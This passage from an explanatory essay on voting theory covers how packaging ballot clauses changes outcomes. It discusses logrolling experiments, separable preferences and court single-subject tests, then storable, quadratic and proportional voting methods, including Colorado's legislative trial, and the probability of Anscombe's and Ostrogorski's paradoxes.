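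In one study, 314 participants each saw either one of these bills or the package. The package won 87 per cent support, against 56 per cent for the parks bill and 45 per cent for the logging bill. When participants explained their decisions, 31 per cent of those who saw the package mentioned losses, compared with 66 and 56 per cent of those who saw the separate bills. In a second study, with 168 participants, the package was more popular than either part for all four such pairs. The same was true in a third study, with 87 participants, for three pairs whose gains and losses matched less exactly, such as injuries from crime and injuries from fires.

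Milkman and colleagues also checked whether people were simply accepting a bill they disliked to get one they liked. In the study with four pairs, they asked how many hours participants would want their legislator to spend working for or against each bill. On average, people wanted 1 hour for the parks bill, 31 hours against the logging bill and 24 hours for the package. If they had added up their opinions of the two bills, they would have wanted about 30 hours against the package.

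So these packages succeeded because each participant looked at the net effect, not because the packages were compromises between people who wanted different things. Looking at the net effect may be an improvement if the question is whether the bills do good overall. But the participants did not live in Community X, whose residents would still lose 100 jobs however many the logging created in Community Y. The experiments show how packaging can help to pass worthwhile policies, but also how it can draw attention away from the people those policies harm.

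The effect also depends on what the package contains. According to UC Santa Barbara, a study led by Renae Marshall found that combining climate policies with other policies did not necessarily increase support for them and could reduce it.

In *Trading Votes for Votes*, Casella and Palfrey (2017) put participants in committees of five, told them how much each of two or three proposals was worth to them, and let pairs trade votes freely before the committee voted. In theory, if pairs trade only when both members gain immediately, trading must eventually stop, because each trade gives both members votes on proposals they care more about in exchange for votes on proposals they care less about. In each version of the experiment, at least two thirds of the committees' final vote distributions were stable, meaning that no pair could gain from another trade. On average, participants also gained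 or gave up votes on the proposals where the theory predicted they would.

However, many of the trades changed no outcome. Participants collected extra votes on the proposals that mattered most to them even when those votes made no difference, perhaps as insurance. Stable results are also not always good. The final position in Riker and Brams's example is stable because no two voters can improve on it by trading, but all three would be better off if they went back to the start.

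Letting people buy votes with money does not remove the problem. In the model in *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes* (Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey, 2012), any trade leaves one person with enough votes to decide the question alone, and the group can do worse than under ordinary majority voting. Casella and Macé conclude from the theory and the experiments that trading votes with other people improves on majority voting only under restrictive assumptions. They see more promise in methods such as storable votes, which take account of how strongly people feel without requiring a deal.

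## The case for splitting only what voters can judge apart

Kadane's proof that automatic division leads to the majority package assumes separable preferences, and so does the theorem that every successful logroll implies a cycle. But people's views on one proposal often depend on whether another passes. Someone may want a new tram line only if the town also builds a tram depot, though their view of the line won't depend on whether the town renames its main square.

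Some writers on voting think this difference should decide what goes into a package. The line and the depot belong in one vote because people's opinion of one depends on whether the other passes, while the square belongs in a separate vote.

### A programme and the tax to pay for it

Suppose three voters consider a childcare programme, P, and a tax to pay for it, T. All three rank the tax without the programme last among the four possible outcomes.

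| Voter | Best | Second | Third | Worst | Vote on P | Vote on T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P alone | both | neither | T alone | for | against |
| 2 | both | neither | P alone | T alone | for | for |
| 3 | neither | both | P alone | T alone | against | against |
| Result | | | | | passes 2–1 | fails 1–2 |

Voter 1 would like the town to run the programme on credit. Voter 2 wants the programme only if it is funded. Voter 3 would rather have neither the programme nor the funding, but wants the programme funded if the town does run it.

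If each voter supports the clauses in their favourite outcome, P passes and T fails, so the town has a programme and no money for it. Voters 2 and 3 prefer both the status quo and the full package to that result. The package also beats the status quo by 2 to 1, with voters 1 and 2 in favour. It therefore beats every other option in a direct vote, but voting on the clauses separately does not produce it.

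This could not happen if all the voters had separable preferences, because then only the clause-by-clause result could beat every other option. Voter 1's preferences are separable because this voter wants the programme and opposes the tax whatever else happens. Voters 2 and 3 want each clause only if the other passes. When they vote on both clauses at once, they have to guess how each vote will go. If voter 3 expects the programme to pass and so supports the tax, the town gets both. If voter 2 instead expects the tax to fail and so opposes the programme, the town gets neither.

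Voting on the clauses one at a time, with each result announced before the next vote, can help. Suppose people again start from their favourite outcomes. If they vote on the programme first, it passes, and voters 2 and 3 then approve the tax. If they vote on the tax first, it fails, and the same two voters then reject the programme. Voters who look ahead pass the package in either order, because they see that the first vote is a choice between both clauses and neither. A council can hold its votes in sequence, but a referendum usually puts all its questions on one ballot.

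Even when voters' views on two proposals depend on each other, a package is not always better. Suppose a town has two possible sites for a swimming pool, and everyone wants one pool but would rather have none than pay for two. Each person's view of one site depends on whether the other is used, but a package of both would offer only two pools or none, so voters need a choice between the sites. The argument for packages applies to clauses that people want together, such as a programme and its funding.

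### A result that nobody chose

Separate votes can also produce a combination that no voter asked for, as in the three-member council that got all three projects. Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker analysed this paradox of multiple elections in 1998. In the council's case, the winning combination tied for last with several others that had no supporters. Brams and colleagues show that the winner can also come last on its own, but only if there are at least 13 voters. Their example concerns elections to three offices, but it works equally well for a library, a pool and a night bus.

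| Combination | Voters who chose it |
|---|---|
| All three | 3 |
| Library and pool | 1 |
| Library and bus | 1 |
| Pool and bus | 0 |
| Library only | 1 |
| Pool only | 3 |
| Bus only | 3 |
| None | 1 |

The library fails 6 to 7, while the pool and the bus each pass 7 to 6. The town gets the pool and the bus, the only combination that no voter chose.

This combination wins because most voters chose something close to it. Nine voters chose a combination that differs from it on one project, three chose one that differs on two, and one chose its exact opposite. It therefore matches 21 of the 39 votes on individual projects, more than any other combination, because separate votes always overrule the fewest opinions. For the paradox to occur with three clauses, each combination that differs from the winner on one clause must attract more voters than its own opposite, and the three margins must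 be fairly similar.

When there are only two clauses and nobody abstains, the winning combination can have the third-most votes of the four possible combinations, but not the fewest. In 1993 the US House of Representatives approved both Clinton's budget and NAFTA, the North American trade agreement. Only 18 per cent of members voted for both, while 36 per cent supported only NAFTA and 32 per cent only the budget. The budget passed on Democratic votes alone, and NAFTA relied heavily on Republicans.

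Brams and colleagues also examined the ballots of about 1.8 million people in Los Angeles County, who voted on 28 statewide propositions in November 1990. Nobody voted for the combination that won in the county, which is less alarming than it sounds. There are about 268 million ways to answer 28 yes-or-no questions, so fewer than 2 million voters must leave almost all of them unused. The most common choice, made by 1.75 per cent of voters, was to abstain on every proposition, closely followed by voting against every one.

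Three of the propositions, all for environmental borrowing, are more informative because three questions allow only eight combinations of yes and no. In the county, two of them won and one lost. Fewer than 6 per cent of voters had chosen that combination, which ranked fifth of the eight, while 26 per cent had voted for all three and 25 per cent against all three. Brams and colleagues call the outcome a hodgepodge, since it favoured the environment on two questions and not on the third.

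But a combination can be nobody's first choice and still be a good compromise, as Brams and colleagues acknowledge. If the 13 voters have separable preferences, the only combination that could beat all the others is the pool and the bus together. The paradox is more worrying when clauses depend on one another, because an outcome that matches most of a voter's choices may then be worthless to them. For example, a voter who wants a programme and the tax that funds it gains little if only the programme passes.

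We cannot tell from the California ballots whether voters saw the three proposals as dependent on one another. Someone who likes environmental spending may vote yes on all three while judging each separately. To detect dependence, we would need to know how that person would have voted on one proposal if another had failed.

### Asking people what their answer depends on

Pollsters can find out whether voters' views on the tax depend on the programme by asking about the tax twice, first on the assumption that the programme will pass and then on the assumption that it will fail. Voter 1 would oppose the tax both times. Voters 2 and 3 would support it in the first case and oppose it in the second, a dependence that a single question about the tax would not reveal.

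The political scientist Dean Lacy found in survey research published in 2001 that many people have non-separable preferences on policy questions, and that these people's answers were more likely to change with question order. Someone who has just heard about a programme may consider a tax with that programme in mind, while someone who hears about the tax first may not. Some apparent fickleness in opinion polls may therefore come from people with firm views about combinations of policies.

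The share of possible rankings that are separable falls from a third with two yes-or-no clauses to under 1 per cent with three, but this does not show how common separable preferences are among voters, because people do not pick rankings at random. Most have no reason to connect a tram line with the name of a square, but many have a reason to connect spending with taxes. A survey about one pair of policies therefore reveals little about how often people would connect another pair.

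### A test for courts

Michael Gilbert would let legislators put logrolls into a single act, but he is stricter about citizens' initiatives. In *Chaos, Direct Democracy, and the Single Subject Rule*, Cooter and Gilbert (2006) argue that legislators can bargain, amend a text and punish colleagues who abuse the process, while thousands of scattered voters can only accept or reject what a sponsor has written. They wanted courts to strike down initiatives that contain logrolls and to cut riders out of the rest. They counted a component as a rider if it would not win popular support by itself. By that standard the tax in the example looks like a rider, because nobody wants it without the programme.

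Their 2010 article, *A Theory of Direct Democracy and the Single Subject Rule*, offers a better criterion. According to a summary from the University of Virginia School of Law, a court should ask whether voters' support for one component depends on whether the other becomes law. If it does, the two form one subject and may be put to a single vote. Otherwise they need separate votes.

Suppose a sponsor puts the programme, the tax and a pay rise for the mayor into one initiative, and an opponent sues. A judge could proceed as follows:

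1. The opponent identifies the components that supposedly belong apart.
2. For each pair, the judge asks whether people could decide on one component without knowing the fate of the other.
3. The opponent, who has the burden of proof, provides evidence, mainly from polls. The sponsor can reply with other polls.
4. If most voters see two components as dependent, they can stay together. If most can judge them separately, the initiative breaks the rule.

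For two of the three voters, the answer on the tax depends on the programme and vice versa, so those clauses stay together. The mayor's pay rise must be split off unless people also connect it with childcare.

*The Politics of Plebiscites* (Hicks, 2011) applies the test to a petition to change the city charter of Tulsa, Oklahoma. Among other changes, the petition would have added three members to the nine-member council, given the mayor a tie-breaking vote on it and moved city elections to coincide with state and federal ones. Its sponsors argued that a separate vote on the mayor's power could cause confusion, since a council of nine could not tie. This is a good example of dependence, though mainly in one direction. A voter may need to know the council's size to judge the tie-breaking vote, but can probably judge the new seats without knowing who breaks ties. The election date seems separate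 from both. The county court, which used a looser standard, let the petition stand.

Hicks, who had advised the petition's opponents, then suggests how a judge might use a poll. If 75 per cent supported putting the mayor on the council but only 38 per cent supported the new seats, the judge could treat the proposals as separable. If 78 and 59 per cent supported them, the judge might let them stay together. But these figures measure each proposal's popularity, not whether voters' support for one depends on the other. Two voters out of three support the programme and one out of three supports the tax, so a judge who followed Hicks would split them, although most voters consider them dependent. The same judge would allow a package of two popular but unrelated proposals. A useful poll has to ask voters whether they would support each proposal if the other passed and if it failed.

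A similar confusion can arise under Maine law. Under the Maine Legislature's *Form of ballot*, officials deciding whether a ballot measure needs more than one question consider, among other things, whether a voter would reasonably have different opinions on the issues. Voter 1 has different opinions on the programme and the tax, but that does not show that the town should vote on them separately. The Bangor Daily News opinion piece *Welfare restrictions, tax reductions are separate issues* (2015) applied Maine's criteria to a proposal that combined welfare restrictions with tax reductions, and concluded that the two were unrelated. Some voters might disagree, because they want lower taxes only if the state also spends less.

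An Alaska initiative would have ended party primaries, introduced ranked-choice voting in general elections and tightened disclosure rules for campaign contributions, according to the Anchorage Daily News article *State challenges ballot measure that would install ranked choice voting statewide* (2020). The state asked for separate votes, and the sponsors' lawyer replied that a split made no sense. Voters might well want ranked-choice voting only if a new kind of primary gave them more candidates to rank. Their view of disclosure seems less likely to depend on either change, but under Cooter and Gilbert's test the answer depends on what the voters themselves think, so intuition is only a rough guide.

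Where polls are missing, courts could look at the campaign. In *Voter Confusion and the Single-Subject Rule*, Elmendorf (2010) would have them start with the purpose sponsors gave in the official ballot pamphlet, then consider advertising, news coverage and surveys. His example is California's Proposition 26, which reclassified many regulatory fees as taxes and also made it harder to pass a bill that raises anyone's taxes, even if the bill lowers taxes overall. In their pamphlet argument, the sponsors mentioned only the first change. Elmendorf thinks most supporters would have disliked the second if they had understood it.

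This evidence concerns whether voters knew what they were approving, not whether they saw the two changes as dependent. Still, Elmendorf would not strike down a clause just because it lacks majority support on its own, if it serves the measure's purpose. A tax that pays for a programme would also pass that test.

### Can a judge find out?

Hasen and Matsusaka (2010), in *Some Skepticism About the "Separable Preferences" Approach to the Single Subject Rule*, object first that the test would block good bargains. The bridge and the school each have one supporter among three voters, so they could pass only as a package. If each project is worth 100 to its supporter and costs each of the other two voters 1, the package produces a net gain of 196. A court applying the test would still split them, because everyone can judge the projects separately. The sponsors might also lack the money to run two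 initiatives.

Voters also disagree about which issues are linked. Hasen and Matsusaka imagine a measure on both same-sex marriage and civil unions that a vast majority supports as a package. If 51 per cent tell pollsters that the two issues are not linked, a judge would have to take the measure off the ballot. The test would not necessarily make ballots simpler, either. It would allow a complicated measure whose parts depend on one another, but forbid a simple one that closed schools on Lincoln's birthday and built a library.

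Polls may also be unreliable evidence for the test. Pollsters can change the answers by changing the wording, and campaigners who knew that a court would rely on polls could run advertisements saying that two issues were really one. Many people may have no settled view on an obscure subject such as redistricting. Lacy's finding about question order strengthens this objection because it implies that the voters whose preferences matter most to the test are also the hardest to poll reliably. Hasen and Matsusaka expect judges to receive conflicting surveys and fall back on their own intuitions, and their research on existing single-subject cases suggests that politics would influence those intuitions.

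Sponsors could exploit the remedy too. If a court removes separable clauses after an election, a sponsor can add a popular clause to win votes and let the court strike it out later, leaving the unpopular part in force.

Cooter and Gilbert (2010), in *Reply to Hasen and Matsusaka*, accept that some logrolls do good but think that the average logroll in an initiative does harm. Bargains tend to benefit everyone affected when the parties can negotiate easily, but voters cannot negotiate with one another, and the sponsors who negotiate in their place do not represent them. Courts already apply vague standards that let judges' ideology affect their decisions. A more objective test should leave fewer cases open to that influence, and sponsors who know the test can draft their measures to comply. Cooter and Gilbert conclude that their critics really object to the single-subject rule itself.

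If a state must have the rule, their question of whether opinions depend on each other is at least more definite than the question of whether two clauses are related. Their argument about the average logroll is weaker, because it shows why sponsors may design bad packages but not how often they do. In *What's Next for the Single Subject Rule?*, a later post for the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Hasen and Matsusaka wrote that they knew of no empirical study showing that multi-subject initiatives had harmed the public. Such harm may still exist, but without studies both sides are arguing mainly from theory.

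Cooter and Gilbert also claim that a ban on logrolls limits each vote to a single policy dimension, where the majority's will is clear. This can fail when clauses are dependent. Suppose voter 3 still prefers neither clause, but now dislikes the tax so much that the programme alone comes second and both clauses third. Passing both clauses still beats passing neither by 2 to 1, and passing neither still beats passing the programme alone by 2 to 1. But the programme alone now beats both clauses, because voters 1 and 3 want to drop the tax. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, even though nobody has traded a vote.

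The change also makes the test ambiguous. Two voters' opinions of the programme still depend on the tax, but only voter 2's opinion of the tax depends on the programme. The judge would have to keep the clauses together if voters were polled about the programme, but split them if they were polled about the tax.

The harm from a mistake depends on what the court does next. Marshfield (2026), in *Against the Single-Subject Rule for the Citizen Initiative*, opposes strict enforcement and suggests that courts explore dividing an initiative into separate questions instead of striking it down. That would protect sponsors who cannot afford to start again. But if a judge wrongly divides the original programme and tax, the town may end up with the unfunded programme, which most voters like less than the status quo. Striking down the whole initiative would have kept the status quo in place. The court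 could prevent this outcome by letting each clause take effect only if the other passes, but that would in effect bundle them again.

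## The case for changing the ballot

A judge who rules on the childcare programme and its tax can only decide whether voters get one question or two. Voter 3 cannot say on either ballot that they want the tax only if the programme passes, and no voter can show that they care more about one clause than the other. People who hold the fourth view blame the ballot for this. Some would let voters choose among combinations of clauses, some would let them show how strongly they feel, and some would guarantee every large group a share of the decisions.

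### Voting on combinations

Two yes-or-no clauses have four possible outcomes, so a ballot could list all four. In *How Should Voting on Related Propositions Be Conducted?*, Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker suggest two ways to fill it in. Under approval voting, people mark every outcome they find acceptable, and the one with the most marks wins. Under the Borda count, they rank the four outcomes, and a first place earns three points, a second place two and a third place one.

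Suppose the three voters in the childcare example each approve of their top two outcomes. The programme with its tax gets three approvals, the status quo two and the unfunded programme one. The Borda count gives these outcomes 7, 6 and 5 points. Both methods choose the funded programme, which did not win under separate votes. However, the result of approval voting depends on how many outcomes each voter approves of. If each approves only of their favourite, the three outcomes tie.

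A smaller change would keep the ordinary ballot but treat a blank as accepting either answer, much like the "yes-no voting" that Brams had proposed with Peter Fishburn. Someone who votes for the programme and leaves the tax blank would then be counted as supporting both combinations that include the programme. Brams and colleagues recounted the Los Angeles ballots on the three environmental propositions this way. Passing all three came first with about 549,000 votes, while the combination that had actually won came fourth with about 202,000.

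The recount does not show that voters would have been happier with all three. Most ballots had no blanks, so each of these counted for only one combination. This favours the largest bloc, which was only about a quarter of voters. The recount would have passed the water bond even though more people had voted against it than for it. A real approval vote would also have collected second choices, which the recount could not recover.

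The main drawback is the length of the list, which doubles with each extra clause. Ten clauses make 1,024 combinations. Brams and colleagues would therefore use the method only for two or three related propositions at a time, and think that ranking more than eight options is probably too demanding. Even if California had sorted its 28 propositions into ten groups, voters would have faced 60 to 90 choices, and someone would have had to decide which propositions were related.

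Computers don't fully solve this problem. Baharav and colleagues proved that it is co-NP-hard to tell whether any combination of clauses can survive a direct vote against every other, so no known method is fast in every case. The result holds even if voters give all clauses equal weight and the computer knows every voter's opinions.

### Voting in sequence

A group can also avoid the long list by voting on the clauses in sequence, as in the childcare example. *A Problem with Referendums* (Lacy and Niou, 2000) shows that this method never selects a combination that would lose to every other in a direct vote, or one that every voter ranks last. The last vote is a choice between two combinations, so the winner beats at least one other. The practical drawback is that a referendum on ten clauses would need ten polling days.

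The order of the votes also matters. According to *Sequential voting rules and multiple elections paradoxes*, sequential voting is well suited to dependent clauses if the group can order the issues so that nobody's opinion on an earlier one depends on a later one. In Tulsa, voters could have settled the size of the council first and the mayor's tie-breaking vote second. No order satisfies the condition for the childcare programme and its tax, because some voters' opinions on each depend on the other.

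The chair's choice of order can then decide the result. In the version of that example with a majority cycle, the funded programme beats the status quo, the status quo beats the unfunded programme, and the unfunded programme beats the funded one. Suppose all three voters look ahead. If they vote on the programme first, they know that a majority would then reject the tax, so they are choosing between the unfunded programme and the status quo, and they choose the status quo. If they vote on the tax first, they know that the programme will pass only if the tax does, so they are choosing between the funded programme and the status quo, and they choose the funded programme.

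With more issues, the results can be much worse. Xia, Conitzer and Lang (2011) found cases in which voters who look ahead end up with an outcome near the bottom of everyone's ranking, and changing the order of the votes does not always prevent this. Even when a different order would help, the chair may not want to choose it. *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, by Fischbacher and Schudy, reports a laboratory experiment in which chairs arranged the order in their own favour and the other members did little to punish them.

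### Storable votes and quadratic voting

Unlike those two methods, *storable votes* directly measure how strongly voters feel. The economist Alessandra Casella developed the system, which lets people save votes for the questions that matter most to them. In a simple version, each voter has one regular vote on every clause and a few bonus votes to add wherever they like.

With *quadratic voting*, *n* votes on one issue cost *n*² credits from the voter's fixed budget. One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9, so the second vote adds 3 credits and the third adds 5. A voter who buys votes until the next one isn't worth its price will buy about three times as many on an issue that matters three times as much. If every vote cost the same, that voter would spend the whole budget on one issue. If the cost rose with the cube of the number of votes, someone who cared four times as much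 would buy only twice as many. Lalley and Weyl argue in *Quadratic voting* that only a squared cost makes votes proportional to what is at stake.

The earlier examples with three voters and three proposals show how storable votes and quadratic voting differ. The table assumes that each voter has two bonus votes under storable votes and buys votes in proportion to their stakes under quadratic voting.

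| What each voter gains or loses | Separate votes | Storable votes | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3, +1, +1 | all pass 2–1, each voter ends at −1 | all fail 2–3, each ends at 0 | all fail 2–3, each ends at 0 |
| +3, −1, −1 | all fail 1–2, each ends at 0 | all pass 3–2, each ends at +1 | all pass 3–2, each ends at +1 |
| +5, −3, −3 | all fail 1–2, each ends at 0 | all pass 3–2, each ends at −1 | all fail 5–6, each ends at 0 |

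Storable votes and quadratic voting both stop the popular proposals that hurt everyone, and both pass the worthwhile projects without a deal. Storable votes also pass the wasteful projects, because a bonus vote shows which project a voter cares about most but not by how much. Voter 1 still has no reason to move both bonus votes from project A to oppose project B, since A would then fail too and voter 1 would still pay for C. Quadratic voting rejects the wasteful projects because a voter with stakes of 5, 3 and 3 also buys votes against the other two projects.

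This assumes that voters think an extra vote is equally likely to change the result on every issue. Three people who knew each other's stakes would not think so. *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (2014) shows that the assumption also fails when a large electorate votes strategically on a single question and pays for votes with money. Even so, the method approaches the best possible result as the electorate grows.

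Using credits instead of money removes the advantage of wealth, but credits reveal only how much a voter cares about one issue relative to the others. Someone who cares deeply about every issue gets the same budget as someone who barely cares about any. A fixed budget does discourage exaggeration, because credits spent on one issue can't be spent on another. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) contrasts this with score voting, where people rate each option on a scale and can give extreme scores without giving anything up. Neither storable votes nor quadratic voting helps with clauses that depend on each other, because voters can't spend credits on the tax on condition that the programme passes.

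*Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (2026) provides theoretical support for asking voters how strong their preferences are, though its results are for single-winner elections. According to the paper, a voting rule that ignores reports of strong preferences can lose a great deal of efficiency, even if reporting is optional. But if no voters choose to report, the best worst-case guarantee is the same as with ordinary rankings.

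### A trial on four Californian propositions

In the laboratory tests reported in *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes* (Casella, Gelman and Palfrey), participants cast more votes when more was at stake, and their total gains came close to the theory's predictions. The stakes in those tests were artificial, but *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences* (Casella and Sanchez, 2017) tested both methods on four measures that campaigners were preparing for California's November 2016 ballot. The measures concerned bilingual classes, immigration status checks, teacher tenure and public votes on large infrastructure bonds.

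Casella and Sanchez recruited 647 Californians online, asked how they would vote on each of the four measures, and had them divide 100 points among the measures to show how much each mattered to them. About half then received one bonus vote. The other half used a simplified form of quadratic voting, in which they could cast four votes worth 1 each, three worth 1.2, two worth 1.5 or one worth 2. To give people a reason to choose carefully, the researchers promised $250 to an organisation working for any measure that passed.

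Neither method changed any of the results, but each group provided only one election. Casella and Sanchez therefore drew 10,000 new electorates at random from each group's answers and tried different assumptions about how people use their votes. On average, a minority won at least one measure in 35 per cent of the electorates with storable votes and 30 per cent with quadratic voting.

They scored these results on a scale where 0 is the result expected from coin tosses and 100 means that the side with more points wins every measure. Storable votes scored 85, compared with 71 for majority voting in the same electorates, and quadratic voting scored 98, compared with 94. Neither difference was statistically significant. Based on the votes participants actually cast, total welfare fell in 28 per cent of the electorates where a minority won at least one measure under storable votes, and in 36 per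 cent of those where a minority did so under quadratic voting.

Part of the problem was how people used their votes. In the quadratic group, 40 per cent chose the single heavy vote, although the points they assigned justified it for only 24 per cent. In the other group, the immigration measure lost narrowly even though its supporters had given it more points in total than its opponents had. The bonus votes should have corrected this, but opponents cast more of them. Casella and Sanchez think this may have been chance, since few people were involved.

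### Colorado's spending bills

The best-known trial in politics was by Democrats in the Colorado House of Representatives. More than 100 bills, costing over $120 million in total, were competing for about $40 million, The Colorado Sun (2019) reported. The year before, each member had picked 15 bills, which produced a "big blob" of bills with similar totals. In 2019, the 41 members each received 100 credits to spend on 107 bills, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *A New Way of Voting That Makes Zealotry Expensive*. A bill on equal pay for women came first by a wide margin, and no member spent all their credits on one bill.

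The vote gave a clearer ranking, but it is hard to say whether it improved the decisions. Chris Hansen, the representative who led the experiment, said that many of the bills would "undoubtedly" have received money under any procedure. Party leaders also funded some low-ranked bills that they considered essential. Two major proposals, on sports betting and taxpayer refunds, received few votes. Hansen's explanation was that members did not want to waste credits on bills that were sure to get money anyway. If he is right, a low total could mean that members did not care about a bill or that they expected it to be funded without their votes. Senate Democrats ranked their favourite bills instead, which the senator in charge thought was more straightforward.

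Members voted anonymously, which Hansen hoped would protect them from lobbying. RadicalxChange's *Plural Voting in the Colorado State Legislature*, an account by the organisation that helped run the votes, says that the votes continued until 2023 and were always advisory. In January 2024 a Denver District Court judge ended the anonymous votes. The court's *Order re: Determination of Questions of Law* (2024) called quadratic voting lawful and useful in itself, but held that legislators could not hide how they had voted. Goodland (2024), in *The votes are in and here's what Colorado lawmakers want to spend*, reported that House Democrats had a new process by that spring. Publishing each member's votes would satisfy the court, but it would also let lobbyists and colleagues check whether a member had kept a promise, which would make vote trading easier to enforce.

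### Guaranteeing a share of the decisions

Measuring intensity would not help a group that loses every vote if it cares no more about the issues than the majority does. Proportional methods would still give that group some of the decisions. *Fair Public Decision Making* (Conitzer, Freeman and Shah, 2016) begins with a couple who disagree about both dinner and a film and could each choose one. The paper defines a person's fair share among *n* people as 1/*n* of the value that person would get by deciding everything.

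No method can always give everyone their fair share, because with only one decision somebody may get nothing. Conitzer and colleagues therefore require only that each person could reach their fair share if one issue were changed in their favour. Letting people take turns deciding issues meets this requirement, but another outcome can be better for everyone. Choosing the outcome with the highest product of everyone's values also meets it and avoids that problem, but this outcome is hard to compute. The guarantee means little in a large electorate. With 100 voters and ten equally important issues, a fair share is a tenth of one issue, so winning any single issue is more than enough.

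Skowron and Górecki (2022), in *Proportional Public Decisions*, protect groups instead. Suppose that 60 of 100 voters want "yes" on all ten issues and 40 want "no" on all ten. Under clause-by-clause voting, the 60 win everything. The Method of Equal Shares works differently:

1. Each voter receives $10 of play money, one dollar per issue, and each decision costs $100.
2. The supporters of a decision split its cost, and the decision with the lowest price per supporter goes first. The 60 would pay about $1.67 each and the 40 would pay $2.50, so the majority buys first.
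3. After six decisions, the majority has spent its $600.
4. The minority uses its $400 to buy the remaining four.

Proportional Approval Voting gives the same result by counting a voter's first win as 1, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/3 and so on, then choosing the outcome with the highest total. A seventh win for the majority would add 60/7, or about 8.6, to the total but remove the minority's fourth win, worth 40/4, or 10.

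The majority gives up four decisions, each of which satisfies 40 people and overrules 60. In total, the proportional result overrules 480 opinions, compared with 400 under clause-by-clause voting. If everyone cares equally about every decision, the group as a whole is less satisfied with the proportional result, so the case for the method has to rest on fairness.

The minority does this well because its members agree on everything. Skowron and Górecki's guarantee is weaker for groups whose members may disagree. In any group of 40 voters out of 100, at least one member must get their way on more than one of the ten issues. The method can also give the minority four issues it hardly cares about, because it uses only yes-or-no votes. It doesn't suit clauses that depend on each other either, since one side might win the programme and the other might block the tax. *Proportionality for Constrained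 Public Decisions* (2024) examines how far proportional methods can work when some combinations are ruled out. *A General Theory of Proportionality with Additive Utilities* (2026) treats independent yes-or-no decisions as part of a more general theory.

Proportional methods also reward a tactic like the one Hansen described in Colorado. A member of the majority can pretend to oppose a decision that the other 59 will buy anyway, and save the money for a closer contest. *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions* (2023) analyses this tactic.

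The method of equal shares has mainly been used in participatory budgeting, where residents choose local projects to fund from a fixed sum. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) describes combining it with ballots on which people distribute points, so that members of a minority can concentrate their points on a project that matters to them. The Polish town of Wieliczka has used equal shares, and AGH University's *How to please voters the method of equal shares* reports that more voters were satisfied as a result. That assessment is not neutral, because AGH researchers helped develop the method. Participatory budgeting also differs from decisions on laws because residents usually cannot vote against a project.

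### Who chooses the issues?

All these methods need a list of issues, so an agenda setter who can no longer bundle clauses may try to control the list instead. Suppose 100 voters use quadratic voting to decide four measures, with 100 credits each. Sixty support all four equally and buy 5 votes for each, for a total of 300 votes per measure. The other 40 care only about stopping one measure, so they each buy 10 votes against it and defeat it by 400 to 300.

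Now the agenda setter adds two more measures that the 40 find just as threatening and the 60 support. The minority must divide its credits among three measures and the majority among six. If voters can cast fractional votes, the minority casts about 231 votes against each measure it opposes, and the majority casts about 245 in favor. The minority loses all three, including the one it had defeated before.

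It is therefore true that whoever controls the list can undo the protection. Even so, the 40 end up no worse off than under ordinary majority voting, where they would lose each measure by 40 to 60. A package could leave them with less choice, because the agenda setter could attach a measure they opposed to one they needed. With separate credits, they can support one and oppose the other.

How much power remains depends on who can add to the list. In Colorado the list consisted of bills already waiting for money, so no single person had written it to suit a plan. The party's leaders still kept their influence by deciding after the vote which results to follow.

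## How often a package reverses the verdict on its parts

The dispute over packages depends partly on how often they overturn the verdict on their clauses. If they almost never do, the example of the council's library, pool and night bus is a curiosity, and a group can save time by voting once. If an agenda setter can easily arrange a reversal, separate votes are worth the trouble. Nearly all the estimates come from invented electorates, because records of real votes rarely contain enough information to estimate the frequency.

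### Random opinions

The simplest model of an electorate, called impartial culture, has every voter decide each clause by a coin toss. In a large electorate, each clause then splits very close to 50–50. A common alternative, impartial anonymous culture, treats every way of distributing the voters among the possible sets of answers as equally likely. Three clauses allow eight sets, from yes on everything to no on everything. This model produces more lopsided votes. With three clauses and a large electorate, the winning side on each clause averages about 64 per cent.

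Mbih and Valeu (2016) used the second assumption in *La vulnérabilité de la règle de la majorité* to calculate how often the paradoxes occur with three clauses as the electorate grows. In 3.1 per cent of cases, most voters lose most of the separate votes, which is Anscombe's paradox. In 17.2 per cent, the vote on the package goes against the verdict on most of its clauses. Both happen in 0.8 per cent of cases, when all three clauses go one way and the package goes the other. The council's case, in which every clause fails but the package passes, accounts for half of these, or about one in 256 of all cases.

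With 99 voters, the chance of Anscombe's paradox falls as packages get longer, to 1.8 per cent for five clauses and 0.2 per cent for eleven, because the winning sides' small advantages add up and leave most voters ahead overall. The chance that a package goes against most of its clauses seems to rise instead, towards 27 or 28 per cent. These reversals may be narrow. When opinions are random, about half of a long list of clauses will pass, so "most" may mean six out of eleven.

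Kelly had earlier simulated coin-toss electorates and found a complete reversal in 3.6 per cent of cases with 21 voters and three clauses, and in 0.7 per cent with seven clauses. Kelly called this the Ostrogorski paradox, but Mbih and Valeu think the simulations measured Anscombe's paradox instead. *On the Probability of the Ostrogorski Paradox* (Gehrlein and Merlin, 2021) studies the strict form, in which a party wins although it is on the minority side of every issue. With three issues and a large electorate, the probability of this stays below 2 per cent, however closely voters follow party positions. With four issues it is nearly zero. Gehrlein and Merlin conclude that the strict form is very unlikely to occur in a real vote with a large electorate.

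That is reassuring about complete reversals, but a group may also care whether any other combination would beat the result of separate votes. In *The Likelihood of a Condorcet Winner in the Logrolling Setting*, Gehrlein, Le Breton and Lepelley (2017) gave each voter a random separable ranking of all the combinations. These rankings can reflect that a voter cares more about one clause than another. With two clauses, another combination beats the result of separate votes in 12.5 or 16.7 per cent of large electorates, depending on which of two assumptions they used. With three clauses, the figure is about 41 per cent. In those cases, a majority could gain from a logroll.

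| Three clauses, large electorate | Chance |
|---|---|
| All clauses fail separately, but the package passes | 0.4% |
| All clauses go one way and the package goes the other | 0.8% |
| Most voters lose most of the separate votes | 3.1% |
| The package goes against the verdict on most of its clauses | 17.2% |
| Some other combination beats the result of separate votes | about 41% |

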